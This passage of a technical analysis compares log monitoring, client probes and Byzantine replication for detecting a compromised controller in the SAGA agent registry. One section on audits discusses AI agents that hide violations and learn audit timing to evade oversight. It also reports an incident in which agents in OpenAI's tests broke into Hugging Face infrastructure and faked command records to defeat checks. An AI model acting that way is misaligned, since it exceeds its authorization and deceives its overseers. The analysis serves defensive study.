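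The recorder's position can change which component appears to be at fault. Laws and colleagues placed a proxy in front of an honest database to imitate a malicious one. A recorder between the proxy and the database would capture the altered write and wrongly implicate the controller. Encrypting the connection prevents anyone along the way from altering messages unnoticed. The verifier then needs the session keys to read the traffic, but both ends hold them, so it can get them from one end if the other does not provide them.

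### Signed acknowledgements and false excuses

Without a trusted recorder, the controller could report that it sent the revocation while the database reports that it never arrived. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection*, call these "he-said-she-said situations". Their later system, PeerReview, resolves many of them by making the receiver log each message and return a signed acknowledgement. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for tracing the causes of failures among several agents, similarly requires an acknowledgement for every delivery so that silently dropped messages can be detected.

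In SAGA, an honest controller reports success only after the database has confirmed the write, so it should always be able to produce the database's signed acknowledgement. If the controller produces one for Alice's revocation, the signature proves that the database received the revocation. If the controller can't produce one, it should not have reported success.

If the database never acknowledges a write, that is weaker evidence of misbehaviour, because the cause may be a slow network. Haeberlen and colleagues therefore call a machine "suspected" if it has not acknowledged a message, and "exposed" if there is proof that it misbehaved. Other machines forward the message to the suspected machine, which is no longer suspected once it acknowledges the message. SAGA's operator could likewise forward Alice's revocation to the database before reinstalling anything.

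Even a complete record of the traffic wouldn't expose a false error message. *TNIC* (2025), which describes a trusted network card, gives the example of a storage machine that falsely reports a full disk. If SAGA's database returned this error for Alice's revocation request, the controller would correctly report to her that the request had failed. The request log, the traffic and the change log would all be consistent. Somebody would have to check the disk itself to discover that it had space.

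Laws and colleagues want to identify the compromised component so that the operator can reinstall only that component, which is quicker than reinstalling the whole system. This is somewhat risky because their attacker may control machines in both the controller and the database, so proof that the controller dropped a revocation does not show that the database is uncompromised. PeerReview has a similar limit. When several faulty machines contribute to a fault, it guarantees only that one of them will eventually be exposed or remain under suspicion.

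### Finding the faulty replica

The traffic record can show which database replica confirmed Alice's revocation, but not always which one caused a conflict inside the group. A lying leader can send different entries to two followers, which may make an honest follower look faulty.

*CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) modifies Raft to solve this problem. The leader hash-chains its entries and signs each hash, and followers send back their own signatures. After a conflict, an auditor collects all the replicas' logs and looks for contradictory signatures, such as the leader's signatures on two different entries for the same position and term.

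The method always identifies at least one culprit when honest replicas have committed conflicting entries. It isn't guaranteed to find more, because one machine is enough to cause the conflict. A leader that discards Alice's revocation causes no such conflict, since none of the logs contains it. Tang and colleagues therefore also let the auditor use clients' receipts. Here the controller is the database's client, and a valid receipt for a revocation missing from every log would be evidence against the database.

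With 256-byte messages, their version reached 87.8% of ordinary Raft's peak throughput and added 44 milliseconds (46%) of latency. In a test with digital-currency software on a wide-area network, it reached 97.8% of the throughput and added 326 milliseconds (14.5%). This slowdown seems reasonable for a registry whose operator would otherwise have to reinstall the whole database group after each conflict.

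### Stolen data

A controller that copies Alice's password to disk can still register her correctly, so comparing the action log with the database won't reveal the theft. Replication makes theft easier, because every replica holds a full copy of the data.

Cogo and Bessani (2019), in *Auditable Register Emulations*, study whether storage machines can keep a reliable record of who has read the data. They show that this is impossible if a single compromised machine holds a full copy, because that machine can return the data without logging the read. They therefore split each value into coded blocks, one per machine, so that a reader needs τ blocks to recover it.

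Suppose at most f machines are compromised. A reader who collects τ blocks may get f of them from machines that log nothing, which leaves τ − f honest log entries. The auditor can't wait for every machine, since f of them may be silent, and those f might be honest machines that logged the reading. The auditor is therefore certain to find only

τ − 2f

records of it. Compromised machines can also invent up to f records to frame somebody. To be believed, an accusation needs at least f + 1 records, so

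τ − 2f ≥ f + 1, or τ ≥ 3f + 1.

If one machine is compromised, reading must require at least four blocks, and the system needs five machines to keep working when one is silent. If readers sign their requests, nobody can invent a record, so one record is enough and reading need only require three blocks. Even the four-block version guarantees only that users who never tried to read anything won't be accused, so someone who started a read but didn't finish it might be accused.

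SAGA could use this method to protect stored email addresses from a compromised database replica. It wouldn't help against a compromised controller, which receives the data before it is split. Cogo and Bessani also assume that whoever writes the data is honest. Passwords would probably be safer if users never sent them. SAGA's users already have signing keys, so they could log in by signing a random challenge, and the controller would have no password to steal.

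Stolen one-time keys may be detected when someone uses them. The thief contacts Alice's agent directly, bypassing the controller, but her agent has a record of which of its keys other agents have used. If the agent reported these keys to the verifier, a key that the controller had never handed out would indicate theft. The design by Syros and colleagues includes no such report, and the thief would already have made contact by the time one arrived.

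### Assumptions whose failure defeats the comparison

Even for the attacks it can detect, the comparison depends on five assumptions:

- No more than g of the 2g + 1 database replicas are compromised.
- The verifier is honest.
- The proxy records every request and response accurately.
- No request can reach the controller except through the proxy.
- The harm appears in the database or in the controller's answers.

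If two of three database replicas are compromised, they can both show the verifier a revocation that they never applied. A verifier that requires only two matching copies will accept it, while one that waits for all three may detect that the honest replica disagrees. If all three are compromised, the change log is worthless, but the verifier may still detect the attack later. Its reconstructed state lists Alice's agent as revoked, so if the controller later hands out one of that agent's keys, the proxy records the answer and the verifier reports a wrong permission. The number of compromised controller replicas matters much less, as long as the request log comes from the proxy and not from them.

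A compromised verifier can raise no alarms, and a verifier that has crashed looks much the same. Each verifier should therefore publish regular signed statements of how far it has read in each log. A second verifier, run by another organization, could check those statements against the same logs. But each additional verifier is another target for data theft, because it sees the decrypted traffic and may briefly hold passphrases.

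A compromised proxy is even more dangerous. Encryption ends at the proxy, so it can answer Alice's revocation request with "success" without logging or forwarding it. The controller and the database still work correctly, and their records contain no errors. Without receipts signed by the controller, Alice cannot tell that it never received her request.

If Mallory's agent can bypass the proxy, it can communicate with a compromised controller unobserved. The controller could give the agent all of Alice's one-time keys and leave the database unchanged, and neither log would record the exchange. Traffic between the controller and the database might still show that the controller read Alice's record when no request required it, unless the controller had kept a copy from an earlier request.

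The remaining assumption fails whenever an agent acts on the world outside the database. Suppose Mallory's agent gets permission to contact Bob's agent and persuades it to send a payment. SAGA's logs would show only the permitted contact. Even a database row reading "payment sent" would prove only that somebody wrote it. The verifier would need the bank's own record, as Zhao and colleagues needed the mail gateway's log to count an agent's emails. They also note that no such record can rule out an action that bypassed every recorded path.

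Receipts signed by outside services could supply some of these records. Figuera concedes that no service had adopted his protocol, Sello, by 2026, and that it fails if every service an agent calls colludes with the agent's operator. A false receipt from one service may stand out if the action should have involved several. A purchase, for example, should leave receipts from both the shop and the bank. Owners also may not see every receipt. A public log that holds twenty of them could return only ten, and all ten would pass verification. An owner could find the others by downloading the whole log, or services could make them easier to find by sending each receipt to several independent logs.

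Detecting a false payment does not bring the money back. Haeberlen and colleagues similarly note that detection comes too late once a cash machine has dispensed the cash. Somebody has to check permission for such actions beforehand. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an email gateway check for a valid permission before it delivers a message. A bank could likewise refuse a payment from Bob's agent until it had Bob's own signed approval for that amount and recipient.

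## Client probes, log monitoring and Byzantine replication compared

Alice can't compare the two logs because she doesn't have access to both. If she distrusts the operator as well as the controller, she can test the service from outside with client probes, which are requests whose correct answers she already knows. Laws and colleagues designed probes that any user can run with ordinary software and no special permissions. They also tested Byzantine replication, which aims to prevent false results and not just detect them, and measured the overhead of each method.

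### Four tests with known answers

The person running the probes registers as a user and then repeats four tests:

1. Try to register another user with invalid credentials. The controller should refuse.
2. Register an agent, revoke it and try to reach it. The attempt should fail.
3. Register two agents whose policies forbid contact between them, and have one ask to contact the other. The controller should refuse.
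4. Register two agents whose policies allow contact, and have one ask to contact the other. The controller should supply the contact details and a one-time key.

A wrong result shows that a fault occurred, but often doesn't show whether the controller or the database caused it. For example, the revocation test fails in the same way whether the controller or the database dropped the request.

Probes can reveal two problems that comparing the logs misses. The test with invalid credentials can expose a controller that skips identity checks. If a compromised proxy answers "success" but discards a revocation request, the revocation test can expose it because the revoked agent remains reachable.

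Probes can't detect data theft. The basic tests also miss subtler attacks. For example, if a controller hands over five one-time keys instead of one, the tests miss it unless the tester's software counts the keys. Laws and colleagues suggest adding finer checks for such attacks.

### How long detection takes

Let m be the number of tests in a cycle and δ the time from the start of one cycle to the start of the next. Let α be the probability that the compromised controller attacks a given test, and q the probability that the test reveals the attack. One test then detects the attacker with probability αq. If the tests are independent, all m of them miss with probability (1 − αq)^m, so a cycle succeeds with probability

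s = 1 − (1 − αq)^m.

The expected number of cycles E follows from a short argument. The first cycle always takes place, and with probability 1 − s it fails and the search starts again. So E = 1 + (1 − s)E, which gives E = 1/s. Each cycle lasts δ, so the expected time to detection is

δ / (1 − (1 − αq)^m).

Laws and colleagues use four tests every 15 seconds, an attack probability of 0.3 and a q of 1. The formula then gives 15 / (1 − 0.7⁴), or about 20 seconds. In their experiment the controller didn't skip identity checks, so the first test could never fail. With only the other three tests, the expected time is about 23 seconds.

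The formula counts whole cycles, so it never gives less than 15 seconds. If the tester spread the four tests evenly, which would take no extra resources, one would run every 3.75 seconds and the first detection would come after 12.5 seconds on average.

To find how often the tester must probe, suppose she wants to detect the attacker within a time T and accepts a probability ε of failing. She runs about mT/δ tests in that time, so (1 − αq) raised to that power must be no more than ε. This gives

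δ ≤ mT · ln(1 − αq) / ln ε.

The table applies both formulas to four tests per cycle, with q = 1.

| Share of requests attacked | Expected detection time with a 15-second cycle | Longest cycle for 99% detection within 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 seconds | 18.6 seconds |
| 10% | 44 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| 1% | 6 minutes | 0.52 seconds |
| 0.1% | 63 minutes | 0.05 seconds |

If the controller attacks one request in a hundred, a tester that runs its four tests every 15 seconds has about a 15% chance of detecting an attack within a minute. To raise that chance to 99%, it would have to run them about every half second. Each run registers five new agents, so at that rate the tester would register more than 800,000 agents a day.

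Laws and colleagues also calculate that an attacker who wants at least a 90% chance of remaining undetected for 60 seconds against the 15-second cycle can attack at most 0.66% of requests. On a service that handles 1,000 requests a second, that allows almost 400 attacks in that minute, although they describe the rate as close to zero.

A slow attacker takes longer to find but doesn't necessarily do more damage. Suppose probes make up a share p of all requests, the attacker picks targets at random, and every attack on a probe reveals itself. Each attacked request then has a probability p of being a probe, so the expected number of genuine requests attacked before the first detection is

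1/p − 1.

The average number of genuine requests attacked before the attacker hits a probe does not depend on the attack rate α. If a quarter of all requests are probes, the average is three. With four single-request probes every 15 seconds among 1,000 requests a second, it is about 3,750. An operator who cares about the total number of victims should therefore set the probes' share of traffic as well as the time between cycles.

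### Probes that the attacker can avoid

All of this assumes that the controller can't distinguish a probe from an ordinary request. Laws and colleagues advise testers to use the same software, network connections and kinds of account as everyone else, to imitate normal patterns of use, and to vary the timing and the tests. An attacker could easily learn a fixed 15-second schedule and behave correctly whenever a test was due.

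The tests look unusual. Few people register an agent only to revoke it seconds later, and one person running the 15-second cycle would register 28,800 agents a day. Spreading the tests over many accounts would help, but SAGA allows each human only one account, so the tester needs a real volunteer for each. With 1,000 volunteers, each would run a cycle about every four hours. If they reused the same agents for the contact tests and registered a new one only for the revocation test, each would register about six agents a day, which might look like normal use by an active developer.

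Even perfectly disguised tests don't help against an attacker who targets one person. If the controller drops only Alice's revocations, everyone else's tests will always succeed. The formula assumes α is the same for every request, but here it is one for Alice and zero for the volunteers. The test with invalid credentials has the same weakness, because the controller can refuse every invalid application except those from addresses Mallory supplies.

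Alice can protect herself better by testing her real requests. After revoking her agent, she can ask a friend, whose agent the policy previously admitted, to try to contact it. To avoid detection, the controller would have to refuse the friend's agent and still admit Mallory's, which is possible but requires the attacker to guess who is checking.

### More audits and more concealment

More frequent probing always helps, as the detection formula suggests, if the attacker behaves the same way regardless of how often it is probed. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Gans and Holden (2026) study what happens when the audited party can respond by hiding its misconduct. In their economic model, an AI agent chooses between an authorized action and a violation, and decides how much effort to put into concealing the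 violation.

In their model, stronger auditing deters some violations, but the agents that still violate conceal more. The probability of catching one of them can therefore fall as auditing increases. The probability of auditing needed to deter a violation is the largest value, over all the ways to conceal it, of

(gain − cost of concealment) / (chance that an audit finds the evidence × sanction).

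Suppose a violation is worth 10 to the agent and the sanction is 100. Without concealment, every audit finds the evidence, so auditing 10% of the time is enough to deter a violation. If the agent can spend 2 to reduce an audit's chance of finding the evidence to 20%, the required audit rate rises to 8 / (0.2 × 100), or 40%. If it can erase the evidence completely for less than 10, no amount of auditing will deter it, however large the sanction.

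The same response can defeat probes. In an invented example, a tester triples the number of probes by shortening the cycle from 15 seconds to 5, and the extra traffic lets the attacker recognize 80% of the tests and leave them alone. The attack probability per test drops from 0.3 to 0.06, and the expected detection time rises from 20 seconds to 23.

Gans and Holden find that rare random audits can deter every kind of agent under three conditions. The evidence must survive attempts to conceal it, the agent must be unable to learn the timing of audits in advance, and the provider must be able to impose a large enough sanction. If an agent can spend resources to learn the timing, the audit probability needed for deterrence has a minimum, however large the sanction. Very rare audits with severe sanctions are the most vulnerable to such spying.

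They apply the model to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by unauthorized means. They kept attacking because they expected a check on how they had obtained the answers and wanted to find ways to defeat it. OpenAI's internal grader made no such check. Some agents developed ways to make a record of computer commands show actions they hadn't taken, but the evidence of the main violation survived attempts to alter it.

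The model applies only partly to SAGA. Gans and Holden assume a provider who writes the agent's training objective and so controls the size of the sanction. An operator who catches a compromised controller can reinstall it and perhaps call the police, but an outside attacker who already has what he wanted loses little. The point about evidence applies more directly. A monitoring verifier checks every request, so an attacker has no audit schedule to learn, whereas with client probes he could learn which requests are probes. The verifier also reads logs that the controller can't alter.

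*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* gives a more optimistic result for tests that an AI can't reliably distinguish from real tasks. In its model, if the tester commits to a testing scheme, more tests can screen out or discipline a misaligned AI as thoroughly as the tester wants, and the screening still works when the AI gets partial hints about which tasks are real. The results seem to differ mainly because of what the tested party can do about the evidence. For SAGA, this is somewhat reassuring if probes are disguised well but imperfectly, as long as the attacker can't use those hints to spot probes reliably.

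### The detection experiment

In the experiment by Laws and colleagues, the verifier used a 100-millisecond window and detected every attack by the malicious controller. The type of attack depended on the protocol and on whether the message was a request or a response. The experiment ran for 60 seconds, and the researchers left the controller running after each detection so they could count the detections.

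For probes against the same controller, which attacked with a probability of 0.3, the formula predicts

⌊3 × 60/15⌋ × 0.3 = 3.6

detections in the same minute, where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. Laws and colleagues write that the probes' detections agreed with the prediction, but the curve they plot is the prediction itself, so the graph isn't independent evidence for how well probes work.

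The two methods differ mostly in coverage. The verifier checks all requests, so its delay doesn't depend on how often the controller attacks. On a service with 1,000 requests a second, a controller that attacked 30% of them would attack about 30 in the first 100 milliseconds. If it attacked only one request all day, the verifier should still report the attack after the same delay, but probes would almost certainly miss it.

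That last case is an inference from the design, because the experiment contained only frequent attacks. The attacks also all came from the controller and were chosen at random. Probes work best against random attacks, while randomness matters little to a method that checks everything. The more serious limit for monitoring is that the attacker didn't adapt to the verifier. The controller never reused an action identifier, held a change back until just before the deadline, or tried to hide an attack among false alarms. Detecting 100% of these attacks is a good first result, but I would not expect that rate to hold against an attacker who knows the algorithm.

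### Agreement before the answer

Byzantine replication acts before anyone receives a false answer. In the full design by Laws and colleagues, four controller replicas have to agree on Alice's revocation and on the result of the ownership check. Four database replicas then have to agree on the change before they commit it. One compromised replica cannot drop the revocation or replace it with another change.

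Alice's software also has to compare replies from different replicas. In PBFT, which the controller could use, a client accepts a result only after f + 1 replicas (two out of four) have returned it. If her software accepted the first reply instead, one compromised replica could still send her a false "success".

Byzantine replication protects against every attack on integrity or availability in the study, as long as the attacker compromises no more replicas than the protocol tolerates. It could also stop the controller from skipping identity checks if each replica consulted the identity service itself. But Laws and colleagues warn that such protocols are hard to program correctly, and that errors in them have caused the kind of vulnerability they are meant to prevent.

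Unlike prevention, detection can still work if a flaw in the shared program lets an attacker take over all four controller replicas. The replicas will then agree on whatever the attacker wants, so Byzantine replication won't stop the attack. Monitoring still works because its request log comes from the proxy and the database runs on a separate group of replicas. Probes also work if the attacker doesn't recognize them.

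The extra agreement requires many more messages. In Raft, the leader exchanges messages with each of the other replicas, so the number of messages grows in proportion to the number of replicas, n. Byzantine protocols often have rounds in which every replica sends a message to every other. Each such round takes n(n − 1) messages, which is 12 with four replicas and 90 with ten.

### Throughput and latency

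Laws and colleagues compared the methods on a single 16-core machine. They used RethinkDB for plain SAGA and BigchainDB, which is built on the Tendermint protocol, for Byzantine replication. The table gives their results for requests to contact an agent, along with properties of each method. "Plain" throughput is that of the replicated version of SAGA without any of the three defences.

| | Client probes | Log monitoring | Byzantine replication |
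|---|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | Any user | The operator | The operator |
| Effect on a false result | May detect it later | Detects it after the waiting window | Prevents it |
| Database replicas for one, two or three faults | 3, 5 or 7 | 3, 5 or 7 | 4, 7 or 10 |
| Share of plain throughput | About 85% | About 95% | About 1% |
| Time for one contact request | 0.32 to 0.34 seconds | 0.32 to 0.34 seconds | 2.45 seconds |

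Probes and monitoring take times in the same range as plain SAGA, so neither adds a delay that a user would notice. With more replicas, throughput was slightly lower for every method, but the general pattern stayed the same.

The 85% throughput for probes was measured with probes making up 25% of the load. Four tests every 15 seconds would be a far smaller share of the load on a busy service, so the throughput and detection results are for different amounts of probing. Laws and colleagues don't say whether the 85% includes the probes. If it does, ordinary users get only three-quarters of it, or about 64% of plain throughput.

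The 1% figure compares two different database products, so some of the gap may come from how BigchainDB stores data and not from the Byzantine protocol. But the researchers replicated only the database, because they judged that it accounts for most of the overhead. The full design also needs a Byzantine controller, which would presumably make it slower still. In the version they measured, a compromised controller could apparently still drop Alice's revocation before it reached the database.

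Taken at face value, the 1% figure means an operator would need about 100 separate Byzantine databases to match the capacity of one plain database, or 400 replicas instead of three. This hardly matters for a small registry that never comes near its capacity, where the delay per request is more relevant.

To put that delay in context, Laws and colleagues had agents carry out three tasks. They assumed that one agent was in Europe and the other in Asia, with the controller on the US East Coast and the database on the West Coast. Adding up their measurements gives these totals, in seconds:

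| Task | LLM thinking time | Messages between agents | Total with plain SAGA | Total with Byzantine replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule a meeting | 8.3 | 0.6 | 9.2 | 11.4 |
| Prepare an expense report | 18.6 | 0.7 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| Write a blog post together | 34.3 | 0.9 | 35.5 | 37.6 |

Byzantine replication makes the meeting task take 23% longer and the blog post task only 6% longer. The delay doesn't apply to every message, because one contact request lets the agents exchange messages until their access token expires. But the researchers assumed that all the database replicas shared a local network. An operator who spread them over several regions, to make it harder to compromise more than one, would add a long-distance delay to every round of agreement. Faster LLMs would also make the 2.45-second delay a larger part of each task.

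### Byzantine replication for sensitive agents only

Laws and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid in which the operator divides users and agents among several shards, each with its own controller and database. Agents with access to very sensitive data go on a shard with Byzantine replication, those that need moderate security go on monitored shards, and low-risk agents can go on plain ones. A router sends each request to the shard that holds the target user or agent. With n shards of equal size, one compromised controller or database can affect only about 1/n of the stored data.

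With b Byzantine shards, the average time for a contact request is

router time + [(n − b) × monitored time + b × Byzantine time] / n.

The printed formula also divides the router time by n, which is probably a misprint. The text describes adding the router time in full, and only that version fits the published result for ten shards, one of them Byzantine. With a router time of about 0.09 seconds, the average is 0.63 seconds, roughly twice the average for plain SAGA.

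A request takes about 0.4 seconds if the agent is on a monitored shard and about 2.5 seconds if it is on the Byzantine shard, so no single user experiences that average. The Byzantine shard also limits total capacity. If it can handle only 1% as many requests as a plain shard and receives a tenth of all requests, it overloads once total traffic across the ten shards exceeds a tenth of what one plain shard could handle. The hybrid makes sense when contact requests to sensitive agents are rare. An agent that approves large payments might qualify, but a popular calendar agent at a bank probably wouldn't, however private its data.

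The router needs protection too, because every request passes through it. A compromised router could report "success" for Alice's revocation without forwarding it. The proxy that records requests should therefore sit in front of the router, so that the verifier can detect the missing change.

A weaker shard can also endanger a stronger one. When Mallory's agent asks to contact Alice's, the Byzantine replicas on Alice's shard handle the request and apply her policy correctly. But that policy admits agents by name, and a plain shard may have registered the agent with that name. An attacker who took over the plain shard could skip its identity check and register an agent with no real person behind it. That agent might satisfy Alice's policy, in which case every replica on her shard would correctly agree to admit it.
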